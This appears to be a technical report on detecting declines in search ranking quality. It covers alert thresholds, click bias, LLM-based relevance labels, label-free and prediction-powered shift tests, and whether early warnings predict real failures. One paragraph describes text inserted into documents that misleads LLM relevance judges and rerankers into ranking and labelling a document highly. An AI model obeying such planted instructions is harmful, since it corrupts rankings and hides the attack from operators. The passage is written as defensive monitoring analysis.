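| One score below the warning limit | Rerun the evaluation and check the data, the index and the labels |
| The drop persists, or the cumulative sum passes its limit | Investigate by query group and by step of the ranking system |
| A candidate's loss could exceed the tolerance | Hold the release and label more queries |
| The previous version beats the current one on today's queries by more than the tolerance | Roll back |
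| Both versions have lost about the same | Repair the index, retrain on recent data or accept that the task has become harder |

According to its alerts page, GOV.UK sets a warning at 90% and a critical alert at 80% for recall in the top three results, and at 85% and 75% for nDCG@10. For any of these alerts, the search team investigates and informs its performance analyst, product manager and delivery manager. The team reports faults it can't fix to Google, which supplies the search engine. How early these fixed thresholds catch a decline depends on the usual score. Recall that is normally 98% can fall about eight points before it triggers a warning, while recall that is normally 91% triggers one after falling about one point.

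The recall check uses queries paired with perfectly matching pages, and it originally ran five times each weekday. Repeating the check can reveal a broken index within hours, although reusing the same queries doesn't make the estimate more representative. The team also requires a successful recall check at least twice a day and a successful nDCG check at least every other day, because a crashed evaluation can't trigger an alarm.

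Unexpected improvements deserve attention too. *MOSS* sends a "suspicious rise" alert when the score rises by 2.0 points, because a sudden jump in a stable monitor is more likely to come from faulty data than from better results.

Another possible cause is a ranking model that has stopped working without raising errors. In the system with the 48-hour shadow phase, a fixed rule supplies the score whenever the language model fails to return a usable one. About 99.95% of calls finish without an error, but only about 99.8% produce a usable score. If the second figure fell to 90% while the first stayed the same, the service would look healthy, but a tenth of the scores would come from the fallback rule. Rolling back the model might not help, because the fault could be in the code that reads its output.

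## Can a warning be raised without fresh relevance labels?

An operator can't compute MRR for new queries without labels that identify the relevant documents. Human assessors may need days or weeks to supply these labels, and most live queries never get any. Other signals are available sooner, but each tracks ranking quality only if some assumption holds.

| Signal | Fresh human labels needed | Assumption |
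|---|---|---|
| Clicks | None | Clicks reflect relevance after a correction for position |
| Labels from a language model | A few, to check the model | The model's error rates stay about the same |
| Retrieval scores | None | Higher scores go with better results |
| Crowding of document vectors | None | Models with crowded vectors are more fragile |
| Growth and age of the collection | None | A changed collection leads to worse rankings |
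| Predicted errors | None | False predictions of failure don't become more common |
| Predicted labels with a few true ones | Some in every period | The labelled queries are a random sample |

One kind of failure can't be detected from the queries, the documents or the model alone. When tax rates change, a page with last year's rates keeps the same text, vector and score. The operator needs outside information to find the error, such as the behaviour of users who have read the page or the judgment of an assessor who knows the new rates.

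### Clicks and position bias

Clicks arrive within seconds and cost almost nothing to collect. Their main weakness is position bias. Users look at the top of the list first and many go no further, so the same document gets more clicks when it ranks higher. A common model of this behaviour has two parts:

- Chance of a click = chance that the user looks at the position × chance that a user who looks will click

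Suppose everyone looks at the top result and half of users look at the second. A good document attracts 60% of the users who look at it, and a weak one attracts 30%.

| Order | Clicks on the good document | Clicks on the weak document | Clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good document first | 60% | 15% | 75 |
| Weak document first | 30% | 30% | 60 |

If a faulty update puts the weak document first, both documents get the same share of clicks. Relevance labels based on those clicks would be the same for both, so nDCG would show no loss from the wrong order. Dividing each document's share by the chance that users look at its position recovers the true 60% and 30%. Operators can estimate that chance by randomly swapping neighbouring results for a small share of users.

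The correction assumes that attention depends only on position, which is false if one result has a large picture or a longer excerpt. Total clicks also fell in the example, from 75 to 60 per 100 searches, and an operator could use that drop as a warning. But total clicks would also fall if the results page began to display the answer itself, which would leave users better off.

Clicks cover only documents that users have seen, so relevant pages that only a new model retrieves have no labels. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model reads the passages, so there may be no clicks.

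The choice of labels can also change the score by more than many alarm thresholds. Wu and Yang scored their full-text BM25 system on the same training data with two sets of labels. Its nDCG@10 was 0.330 with labels based on click-through rates and 0.364 with a smaller "raw" set. Switching from the raw labels to the click-through labels would lower the score by 9% without any change in the rankings.

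### Labels from a language model

A language model can read a query and a document and judge whether the document is relevant, so an operator can have labels for a day's queries by the next day. In May 2023, researchers at Microsoft Bing announced that they were using GPT-4 to label relevance and had found its labels as accurate as those of crowdworkers. Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation*, review this and other early work, and caution that researchers had not yet tested the findings extensively. They also note that a fixed model with controlled settings can give the same label each time, whereas human assessors get tired and are influenced by the documents they have already read.

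Pinterest has since built such labels into its live experiments. For monitoring, the main question is how well the labels agree with human judgments, but a single agreement figure can make them look better or worse than they are. If 90% of the documents are irrelevant, a model that rejects everything agrees with the assessors 90% of the time. The human labels may also be wrong. Schmidt and colleagues found many positive labels on documents that people judged not useful, so a model that disagrees with a label may be right.

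Even a model with a known error rate makes drops look smaller than they are. Suppose an operator tracks the share of queries whose top result is relevant. Let s be the chance that the model accepts a relevant result and f the chance that it accepts an irrelevant one. Then:

- Measured share = s × true share + f × (1 − true share) = f + (s − f) × true share

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a fall in the true share from 60% to 50% appears as a fall from 62% to 55%. The measured drop is 7 points instead of 10, and an operator who knows s and f can correct for this.

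A change in the error rates is more dangerous because it can hide the drop almost completely. If the collection fills up with fluent but unhelpful pages while f rises to 0.3, the measured share after the fall is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60%. The operator sees a loss of 2 points instead of 10. The operator can detect a change in f only with new human labels, and so needs to check a random sample regularly, including documents that the model rejected.

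Attackers can also change the error rates deliberately. According to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Tamber and Lin showed that text inserted into a document can mislead language models that judge relevance. Yin and colleagues found the same weakness in rerankers. If an operator uses similar models to rank and to judge, an inserted instruction could both move a document to the top and get it labeled relevant, so MRR could rise during a successful attack.

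Using one language model to evaluate another looks circular even without an attacker. Alaofi and her colleagues answer that the judge can be a form of "slow search", a system too slow for live use that evaluates and trains a faster one. This works if the extra time produces better judgments, but it doesn't help with errors that both models learned from similar training data. Alaofi and her colleagues also argue that evaluation still needs a basis in human assessment.

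### Retrieval scores as a sign of confidence

Query performance prediction estimates how good a query's results are without using relevance labels. Some methods use only properties of the query, such as how rare its words are. Others use properties of the results, such as the scores the retriever gave them. If a high top score usually meant a good result, a fall in the average top score could serve as an alarm.

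Abdallah and colleagues tested this idea on BRIGHT with 14 retrievers. They counted a query as successful if a relevant document appeared in the top 5, 10, 25 or 50, and checked whether successful queries had higher top scores. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful query has a higher top score than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows results for seven of the retrievers, with success defined as a relevant document in the top 10.

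| Retriever | nDCG@10 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.5 | 0.602 |
| GTE-Qwen1.5 | 22.5 | 0.594 |
| Diver | 29.4 | 0.584 |
| ReasonIR | 24.1 | 0.555 |
| SBERT | 14.9 | 0.544 |
| BGE | 13.7 | 0.538 |
| Instructor-L | 14.2 | 0.528 |

Across all retrievers and cutoffs, AUROC ranged from 0.508 to 0.611. The best retriever, Diver, had twice BM25's ranking quality but a slightly less informative top score. A retriever's scores only need to put the documents for one query in the right order, so a score of 0.8 can mean different things for different queries.

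A score that only weakly predicts whether a single query succeeds could still be useful when averaged over many queries, but this takes a lot of data. If the scores of successful and failed queries follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.60 means that the two groups' average scores differ by 0.36 standard deviations. A fall in the success rate from 60% to 50% then lowers the overall average by only 0.036 standard deviations. Detecting this difference between two separate samples, with 80% power at the 5% level, takes about 12,000 queries in each. With true labels, about 385 queries in each would be enough to detect the same fall in the success rate.

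A busy search service gets 12,000 queries in minutes, so it can easily collect a large enough sample. The harder problem is that anything else that shifts the average score by 0.036 standard deviations, such as slightly longer queries or a new batch of documents, would look the same as the loss. A new version of the retriever may also use a different range of scores, which would make comparison with the old average meaningless.

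Another of the study's experiments shows how acting on such signals can worsen ranking. The researchers combined BM25 with dense retrievers and, for each query, gave more weight to the system whose top scores stood out more from the rest. ReasonIR's nDCG@10 fell from 24.1 to 14.6, almost the same as BM25 alone. With equal weights for every query, it fell only to 21.2.

The AUROC test covered only the simplest predictor, the top score. Abdallah and colleagues suggest normalising the scores, checking whether several retrievers agree, or training a separate model to estimate confidence. These may work better, but an operator would need labelled queries to train or check them.

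### Crowded document vectors

A dense retriever's document vectors may show a sign of fragility before any query arrives. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* measures the average cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of document vectors from each model. A high average means that the vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions. The paper then correlates this average with the models' losses on altered queries. A correlation of 1 would mean that the losses rise exactly in line with the crowding.

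| Alteration | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Synonym | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

On MS MARCO, crowding also correlated with larger losses from reordered words (0.92) and more successful attacks with planted documents (0.91). Its correlation with losses from paraphrasing was inconsistent and was significant only on HotpotQA. The researchers also tested two other model properties. A measure of how evenly the vectors use all their dimensions gave inconsistent results, and the average spectral norm, which reflects how strongly a model's layers can amplify small changes, had no significant correlation with any loss.

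The correlations rest on only seven retrievers. The researchers left out Contriever because its scores depend on the length of the vectors as well as their direction. With seven points, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.92 runs from about 0.54 to 0.99, and for 0.71 it includes zero. The models also aren't independent, since at least two of them build on Qwen3 language models. The pattern repeats across datasets, which makes pure chance unlikely, but mostly with the same seven models.

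A correlation can also be strong when the models differ little. On MS MARCO, synonyms lowered the scores of all the retrievers by 22–27%. Crowding predicted very well where each model fell within that range (a correlation of 0.97), but an operator who chose the least crowded model would still have lost more than a fifth of the ranking quality. Crowding is a more useful signal for misspellings, which lowered these models' scores on MS MARCO by 6% to 27%.

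The researchers tested whether crowding causes fragility by training the smallest Qwen3 retriever with a penalty for similar document vectors. Average similarity on FiQA fell from 0.801 to 0.139 and nDCG@10 stayed at 35.5, but the model didn't become consistently more robust to altered queries. Crowding is therefore more useful as a diagnostic sign than as a training target, at least with this method and model.

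The arithmetic of vector search suggests one possible reason. Suppose every document vector d includes the same extra component m. The score of a document for the query q is then:

- q · (d + m) = q · d + q · m

The term q · m is the same for every document, so it has no effect on the order. Removing m could make the vectors far less similar to one another and leave every ranking as it was. (If the system then rescales the vectors to equal length, the order can change somewhat.)

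Crowding can help an operator choose between models before release, but it is of little use for detecting decline in service. The average similarity does not change unless the model or the documents change, even if users start making twice as many spelling errors. It may also rise after new documents arrive simply because many of them are about the same subject. A high value is a reason to run query probes, which measure any loss in ranking quality directly.

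### A weekly rule based on growth and age

Operators can also watch the collection itself. Wu and Yang designed a rule for deciding when a scientific search engine should update its index. Each week, it calls for an update if either of these conditions holds:

- **Burst:** the number of new documents per day is more than three times the average for the first four weeks.
- **Drift:** at least 80% of the indexed documents are stale, and the coverage gap is at least 3%.

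A document is stale when its publication date is older than a chosen limit. The coverage gap is the number of documents in the live collection minus the number in the index, divided by the number in the index. The rule also records how many days the index has fallen behind compared with its starting point, but that figure doesn't trigger an update.

The collection for the first period had 869,902 documents, so the 3% gap in the drift condition is about 26,000 documents. The collection included 173,031 papers published in March alone, or about 5,600 a day. If new papers entered the live collection at that rate, the gap would reach 3% in five days. The other half of the condition, the share of stale documents, would then usually decide whether the condition held.

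In 2025, the rule called for two updates in the first period, five in the second, and one in the third. Bursts alone triggered the first seven, and the last also reflected drift. Measured ranking quality was lowest in the third period, when the rule fired least, so the rule would have been a poor direct alarm for low quality.

The same sequence could fit an early warning, in which the many papers added in the summer caused the autumn losses. Three periods are too few to distinguish these explanations. Wu and Yang call their analysis qualitative and leave it to future work to test whether the triggers predict changes in ranking quality. Their training labels couldn't have shown a benefit from updating, because the relevant documents were in the collection before the first period began.

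The rule can still be useful for maintenance, because new papers can't appear in the results until they are indexed, whatever their effect on nDCG. But the rule measures how much the collection has changed, and a large change may do no harm.

### A test for harmful shifts without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, try to detect only the changes that do harm. They adapt the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which requires labels for live data, by training a second model to predict where the first one will fail. For a ranking model, the error could be 1 − reciprocal rank, and the second model could predict it from the query and the retrieved documents. The method has five steps:

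1. Train the error predictor on labelled data.
2. On other labelled data, choose a limit above which a true error counts as high, and a limit above which the predictor flags a query. The researchers search for the pair of limits that catches the most high errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.
3. In live use, track the share of queries that the predictor flags.
4. Subtract the share of false flags found in step 2 and a margin for sampling error. The result is a lower bound on the share of live queries with high errors.
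5. Sound the alarm if this bound exceeds the normal share by more than the tolerance, after allowing for sampling error there too.

The limits make it possible to use a poor predictor, because the test only requires it to separate many of the high errors from the low ones. In the researchers' experiments on tabular data, the predictors could do this even though they explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors.

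Suppose 30% of the labelled queries have high errors. The predictor correctly flags 20% of all queries and falsely flags another 5%, for a total of 25%. Later it flags 40% of live queries. If the two sampling margins are 2 points each, the lower bound on the share with high errors is 40 − 5 − 2 − 2 = 31%. The normal share plus its own margin is 30 + 2 = 32%, so with a tolerance of zero there is no alarm, although the share of flagged queries has risen by more than half.

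The bound is cautious because it leaves out all the high errors that the predictor misses. Amoukou and colleagues therefore propose a more sensitive version, which compares the lower bound with the share of correct flags in the labelled data. In the example, the limit is then 20 + 2 = 22%, and the alarm goes off. However, this version can also set off the alarm when the predictor catches more of the errors that were always there.

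The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that false flags make up no larger a share of the live queries seen so far than of the labelled ones. This assumption fails if the predictor flags new queries only because they look unusual. In the example, the flags could rise from 25% to 40% because false flags rose from 5% to 20% while correct flags stayed at 20%. The more sensitive version would then raise an alarm even though nothing had got worse.

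In the researchers' experiments, the assumption held only about half the time. When it failed, the excess of false flags was often less than 1 percentage point, which would rarely matter. But the experiments covered particular kinds of shift, and an operator without live labels can't measure the excess in a new case.

The method rarely gave false alarms but missed many real losses. On US census data, the researchers trained a model for each state in 2014 and applied it to other states and later years. The test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The older test detected 1% when it was simply given predicted errors. The new test missed shifts partly because any increase in error, however small, counted as harmful.

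On artificial shifts in four other datasets, the new test detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler method detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. But a shift counted as harmful for each method only if the same test would have detected it using true errors. Of the 7,273 shifts, 2,971 were harmful by this definition for the new test and 1,218 for the simpler method, so the two detection rates are for different sets of shifts.

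With 8,593 live examples, Detectron, a rival method that works on complete batches of data, caught 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The new test caught 74% of harmful shifts, and 4% of its alarms were false. An operator who can check alarms easily might prefer Detectron, while one whose alarms stop a service would probably prefer the new test.

### Many predicted labels and a few true ones

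A few fresh labels remove the need to trust the predictions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* describes how to use a large number of predicted labels and correct their bias with a small number of true ones. In its basic form, the estimate is:

- Corrected risk = risk on the unlabelled queries, using predicted labels + (risk on the labelled queries, using true labels − risk on the same queries, using predicted labels)

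Suppose a language model labels the results for 5,000 queries and the measured risk is 0.36, which corresponds to an MRR of 0.64. Assessors label the results for another 200 queries. On those 200, the risk is 0.44 with the assessors' labels and 0.38 with the language model's labels. The language model's labels therefore understate the risk by 0.06, and the corrected risk is 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42.

The correction works on average even if the language model is very inaccurate, because the model's bias appears in both groups of queries and cancels out. As in the fully labelled test, the labelled queries must be representative of the live ones. Otherwise the model's bias may differ between the two groups and not cancel out.

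Inaccurate predictions can make the estimate noisier, however. The method deals with this by multiplying both terms that use predicted labels by a weight, η. For n labelled and N unlabelled queries, the weight that gives the least noise is:

- η = covariance of the true and predicted losses ÷ ((1 + n ÷ N) × variance of the predicted loss)

The table applies this to the example, assuming that the losses from both kinds of label have a standard deviation of 0.4.

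| Correlation of true and predicted loss | Standard error, 200 true labels only | Standard error, η = 1 | Standard error, best η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| 0.4 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.026 |

"True labels" here means labels for 200 queries. With good predictions from the language model, the estimate is about as precise as one from 520 labelled queries. Giving poor predictions full weight makes the estimate worse than ignoring the language model would. The researchers estimate the best weight from earlier periods only, because choosing it from the current data could bias the result.

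The alarm rule and its guarantee against false alarms are otherwise like those of the fully labelled test. The guarantee holds even if the predicted labels are inaccurate, but a bad labelling model delays the alarm.

The researchers tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples at each step. In one test, they gradually added noise to images that a model had to classify. In another, they began giving a small language model questions that were too hard for it.

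| Test | Risk passes the limit | Alarm, prediction-powered | Alarm, true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | step 600 | step 760 | step 800 |
| Question answering | step 280 | step 500 | step 530 |

The alarm came 30 to 40 steps earlier than with true labels alone, so it needed 30 to 40 fewer labelled examples. That is a modest gain from 15 times as much unlabelled data, and the question-answering alarm still came 220 steps after the limit. A monitor from a research group other than Amoukou's used no live labels and raised no alarm during the image test. All these times come from experiments that permitted a false alarm rate of 25%, and a lower permitted rate would delay the alarms.

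Better labelling models led to earlier alarms in the question-answering test, as the table shows.

| Labelling model | Average step of the alarm, η = 1 | Average step of the alarm, η estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 528 | 509 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The alarm came hardly any earlier with full weight on the weakest model's labels than with true labels alone. Estimating the weight helped with every labelling model, especially the weaker ones.

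### Applying these tests to rankings

Neither study tested a ranking model. Amoukou and colleagues used images and tabular data, and the prediction-powered study used images, question answering and a telecommunications task. The mathematics also applies to reciprocal rank, though near-copies of a query cause the same problem as in the fully labelled test. True labels are also harder to obtain for rankings, because assessors may have to read several documents for each query instead of choosing one answer.

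The error predictor is likely to be the most serious difficulty for the test without live labels. Retrieval scores are an obvious input, but on BRIGHT the top score predicted errors barely better than guessing. A predictor could combine many more features, such as query length, subject and agreement between retrievers. An operator can test the predictor on held-out labelled queries from a later period by checking how many failures it flags.

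Prediction-powered monitoring looks more practical for rankings, because a language model can supply the predicted labels and the guarantee doesn't depend on their accuracy. MRR also requires fewer true labels, because an assessor can read down the list and stop at the first relevant document. For the five original queries in the worked example on typing errors, that takes 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 10 = 18 judgments instead of 50. For nDCG@10, the assessor has to grade all ten results and also needs to know about good documents that the system missed.

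## Do these warnings come early, and do they predict real failures?

An accurate MRR for this week, measured with or without human labels, doesn't show what users will experience next month. Researchers have tested whether a few other AI monitors give early warning of failures, mostly with disappointing results. No one seems to have tested this directly for ranking metrics.

### What would validate an early warning

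A test needs an independent definition of failure, such as a week in which abandoned searches rise by a fifth. It should then report four results:

- Lead time = date of the failure − date of the alarm.
- Share of failures caught = failures with an alarm shortly before them ÷ all failures.
- Share of false alarms = alarms with no failure shortly after them ÷ all alarms.
- Gain over the outcome = lead time − lead time of an alarm on the outcome itself.

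A warning has to come early enough to finish the repair before the model fails. One day is enough to restore an old model, but not to collect labels and retrain.

Suppose an operator has four years of weekly records with 10 failures. An alarm on MRR went off 20 times, and six of those alarms were each followed by a different failure within four weeks. The alarm caught 60% of the failures, and 70% of the alarms were false.

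If 6 of 20 alarms precede a failure within four weeks, that may be no better than luck. With 10 failures in 208 weeks, a randomly chosen week has about an 18% chance of a failure in the following four weeks. Twenty random alarms would therefore precede a failure 3.6 times on average, and at least 6 times in about 14% of cases. If the operator counted an alarm as correct whenever a failure followed within six months, a random alarm would be correct 72% of the time. The operator should therefore choose the window before looking at the results.

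The MRR alarm must also do better than the simplest alternative, an alarm on the outcome itself. If an alarm on abandoned searches would have gone off just as early before five of the six failures, the MRR alarm helped only once.

If engineers repair the index after an alarm and no failure follows, the records will show a false alarm, even if the repair prevented a failure. The operator can avoid this by testing the alarm on archived data from a period when nobody acted on it.

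Testing an alarm on healthy periods matters as much as testing it on failures, and a few healthy periods are not enough to show that false alarms are rare. If an alarm stays silent through n independent healthy periods, the 95% upper limit for its false alarm rate per period is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 78% for two periods and 22% for twelve. Lowering the limit to 5% takes at least 59 silent periods.

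A non-exhaustive search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tests whether a ranking metric gives early warning of real failures. Wu and Yang's proposed rule for changes in a collection is also untested as a predictor. The closest work on retrieval is *Re:CAP* (2026), which audits retrieval-augmented systems in service without needing labels for each query. It measures the normal variation between repeated runs and attributes any larger change to the retrieval side, for example to a refreshed index or a new embedding model. This attribution holds only while the rest of the pipeline stays fixed, so an unannounced update to the language model could be mistaken for a retrieval fault. The method helps to find the cause of a change rather than predict a failure.

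### Tests of lead time in other systems

The closest tests come from language models. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, studied whether a model's internal vectors can be used to detect early that its training has gone wrong. Wang trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, normally for 300 steps in each of three runs, then split each run into four branches. One branch continued as before. Another used a learning rate 15 times too high, a third repeated the same eight examples, and the fourth switched to a new subject (school mathematics) at a raised learning rate.

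Every 10 training steps, Wang computed five statistics that describe how the model's internal vectors are spread out, and ran a cumulative-sum chart on each to detect both rises and falls. Wang compared these with the held-out loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a fixed text that it never trains on. Wang set the alarm limits for each run using only the healthy branches of the other two runs.

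| Damage | First alarm from the vectors | First alarm from the loss | Lead of the vectors in the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | 10–20 steps | 10 steps | 0, −10, −10 |
| Repeated examples | 20–30 steps | 20–30 steps | +10, −10, 0 |
| New subject | 20–60 steps | 10 steps | −10, −20, −50 |

The vector monitor detected the damage in all nine cases, but it did so earlier than the loss in only one, by a single measurement. It also gave false alarms on all three healthy branches, while the loss gave none.

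The direction of the change was also unreliable. In a separate set of longer runs, repeated examples made the held-out loss 75% worse than in healthy training, but RankMe rose. Many researchers expect this statistic to fall when a model deteriorates, so an operator who watched only for falls would have picked the worst model as the healthiest. (The "rank" in RankMe is a linear algebra term, unrelated to search ranking.)

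For rankers, Wang's results are stronger evidence against relying on signals such as crowded document vectors than against relying on MRR. MRR on a frozen reference set is closer to the held-out loss, since both measure how well the model does its task. The results suggest that an operator who has such a set should measure MRR on it often rather than rely on the geometry of document vectors.

Wang's experiment gives some support for using small drops in a precise metric as early warnings. Wang also defined a more serious level of damage, a loss 0.30 nats (the unit of the loss) above that of the healthy branch. The new-subject branches took 190 to 220 steps to reach it, while the sensitive alarm on the loss went off after 10, about 180 to 210 steps earlier. But nobody corrected the training in this experiment, so the damage kept growing, whereas a small drop in live MRR may pass by itself.

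*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) found no signal that met its stricter definition of an early warning. A signal had to detect a scheduled change within 33 turns, go off before an accuracy alarm in the same conversation, keep false alarms at the permitted rate, and do all this for more than one model. The test used 100-turn conversations in which a model kept track of something like a budget or a warehouse, with an exact answer to check at every turn.

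In the main condition, where the models received the full conversation so far, they answered about 60% of the questions correctly in turns 1 to 5 but only about 10% from turn 21 onwards. The detectors had no healthy period to use as a baseline. Search operators face the same problem if they set a baseline after a bad release.

In a second condition, Şenol removed this early collapse by replacing the conversation with a correct summary of the task. One candidate signal was logical coherence, which can be measured without correct answers. In conversations where both the coherence and accuracy alarms went off, the coherence alarm came first in 3 of 5 for GPT-4o-mini, 0 of 2 for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 7 for Gemma 3 12B. The GPT-4o-mini result alone would have looked like a modest success. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

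Some of the failure came from a shortage of data. Suppose a monitor averages the last W answers from each of m conversations, and accuracy falls from p₀ to p₁. The smallest drop it can detect with 80% probability, at a 5% false alarm rate for one check, is roughly:

- Smallest detectable drop = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ √(m × W)

With a starting accuracy of 0.8 and 20 answers per conversation, the formula gives 0.24 for one conversation, 0.10 for six and 0.05 for eighteen. Repeated checks raise all three figures. A search operator can apply the same formula to the share of queries with a relevant result near the top. Only a very large loss will be detectable in one user's session, so the operator has to pool sessions.

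### Is a changed output a worse output?

Some monitors check only whether a system's output has changed, without measuring its quality. The best results for such a monitor come from driving. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a car's path and explains the plan in words. They ran 1,996 scenes with clean camera images, then repeated them with noise, fog or altered brightness. An alarm went off whenever the explanation changed. They called a planned path unsafe if it moved more than 5 m from the one planned with clean images.

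| Camera noise | Unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs caught | False alarms among safe outputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.873 |
| Severe | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.681 |

The alarm works well under mild noise but much less well under severe noise, when it matters most. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that the part of the model that generates explanations defaults to familiar phrases when it can no longer extract much information from the image.

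The label "unsafe" may overstate the danger. The 5 m distance appears to combine all 64 points of the path. If so, it corresponds to a typical shift of 5 ÷ √64, or about 0.6 m per point, which changes the plan but does not necessarily cause a crash. The alarm also has no lead time in the sense used here, because the model produces the explanation and the path in the same run.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the failures are. Under mild noise, 82% of the alarms were correct because almost a fifth of the outputs were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 0.8% of all outputs would raise a correct alarm and 4.1% a false one, so only about 16% of the alarms would be correct.

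A larger obstacle is that the alarm requires the clean image, which a car driving in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a separate model to recognise the risky ones, but they have not tested either. Query probes also require a clean input, but the evaluator already has one. For a live query with a typing error, a spelling corrector could supply an approximate clean version, and the operator could check how far the rankings for the two versions differ.

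A stable output can also be wrong. In Şenol's full-history conversations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, while the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model kept repeating the same wrong version of the facts. Similarly, a ranker that returns the same outdated tax page every day would look stable.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) provides an example of the opposite case, in which the results change a lot and nothing gets worse. In its system, a language model judges whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If the model is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it gives no verdict. The researchers used labelled examples to set the confidence thresholds so that the error rate among the accepted verdicts should stay below a chosen target.

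About three months later, they searched again for the same 2,000 questions from each of two datasets. They measured the overlap between the old and new top three pages, where 1 means no change. It was only 0.30 for TriviaQA and 0.24 for HotpotQA. Ignoring the order of the pages, it was 0.47 and 0.40. (Two lists of three pages that share two pages have an overlap of 0.5, because they contain four different pages in total.)

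With the old limits and the new pages, the error rate stayed below every target. At a target of 15%, it went from 14% to 13% on TriviaQA and stayed at 13% on HotpotQA. The share of answers that received a verdict rose only from 91% to 94% on TriviaQA and stayed at 49% on HotpotQA. At a target of 20%, the same judge could accept 74% of the HotpotQA answers when it could search, but only 5% when it could not.

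An alarm based on the overlap between old and new results would have gone off needlessly, and so might one based on MRR if its labels covered only the original pages. But the test used one judge and trivia questions whose answers rarely change, so it doesn't show that turnover in results is equally harmless for news or medical advice.

### Do better rankings lead to better answers?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a drop in a ranking metric can predict harm to users only if worse rankings lead to worse answers.

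*Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 retrieval set-ups in several systems that write answers. It used two datasets, one with 19 detailed requests for reports and the other with 55 short questions. For each request or question, assessors had listed the facts that a complete answer should contain. The researchers measured answer coverage, the share of these facts that an answer included with a citation to a supporting document.

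They then calculated how closely answer coverage correlated with ordinary nDCG and with α-nDCG. They based ordinary nDCG on relevant documents and α-nDCG on the listed facts, with less credit for repeated facts. The table shows the correlations across individual requests.

| Answering system | Reports, α-nDCG | Reports, ordinary nDCG | Short questions, α-nDCG | Short questions, ordinary nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
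| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Bullet List, ten queries | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| LangGraph, repeated searches | 0.33 | −0.02 | not tested | not tested |

For reports, ordinary nDCG had almost no correlation with answer coverage. α-nDCG correlated more strongly, but a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only 31% (0.56²) of the variation in answer coverage, and a correlation of 0.26 accounts for 7%.

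These correlations may also overstate how useful a ranking score is for monitoring, because they mix differences between requests with differences between retrieval set-ups. Some subjects are both easy to search and easy to write about, which would produce a correlation even if better retrieval never improved an answer. Monitoring requires evidence of how answers to the same requests change when retrieval gets worse.

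Averaging over requests deals with this because every set-up then faces the same requests. On the reports, the correlation between average α-nDCG and average answer coverage was 0.81 for GPT-Researcher with one query, but only 0.29 for LangGraph. With 15 set-ups, the 95% intervals are about 0.51 to 0.93 and −0.26 to 0.70, respectively. The correlations differed even more when the ranking scores came from another benchmark with a different aim. The correlation between ordinary nDCG on the short questions and coverage on the reports was 0.90 for GPT-Researcher with one query, but only 0.09 for LangGraph.

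LangGraph probably weakens the link between ranking quality and answer quality because it checks what is missing and searches again. α-nDCG was 0.349 with BM25, the weakest retriever, and 0.653 with one of the stronger combinations, but LangGraph's answers covered 49.0% of the facts in both cases. An operator who saw the ranking score fall that far would have wrongly expected much worse answers. Weaker retrieval may still cause other problems, such as extra searches and slower answers, so the number of searches per request is worth recording too.

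Answers can also get worse when the ranking improves. On the short questions, adding a reranker to BM25 raised α-nDCG from 0.450 to 0.633, but GPT-Researcher's coverage with three queries fell from 51.2% to 26.3%. With one query, coverage stayed at about 50%, so a fault in the three-query run seems more likely than an effect of the reranker. In either case, an alarm based on drops in ranking quality would have missed the failure. In a separate test on videos, reranking improved α-nDCG for all five retrievers, but the articles written from the results covered slightly fewer of the expected facts in four of the five cases. The articles also became more accurate in four of the five cases.

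Experiments that deliberately damage the retrieved text give stronger evidence of cause and effect. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) replaced retrieved chunks with random ones. When the noise rose from 10% to 30%, answer quality fell almost in proportion to retrieval quality. The share of questions with a correct chunk among the results fell 21%, from 0.711 to 0.561, and answer F1 fell 19%, from 0.548 to 0.442.

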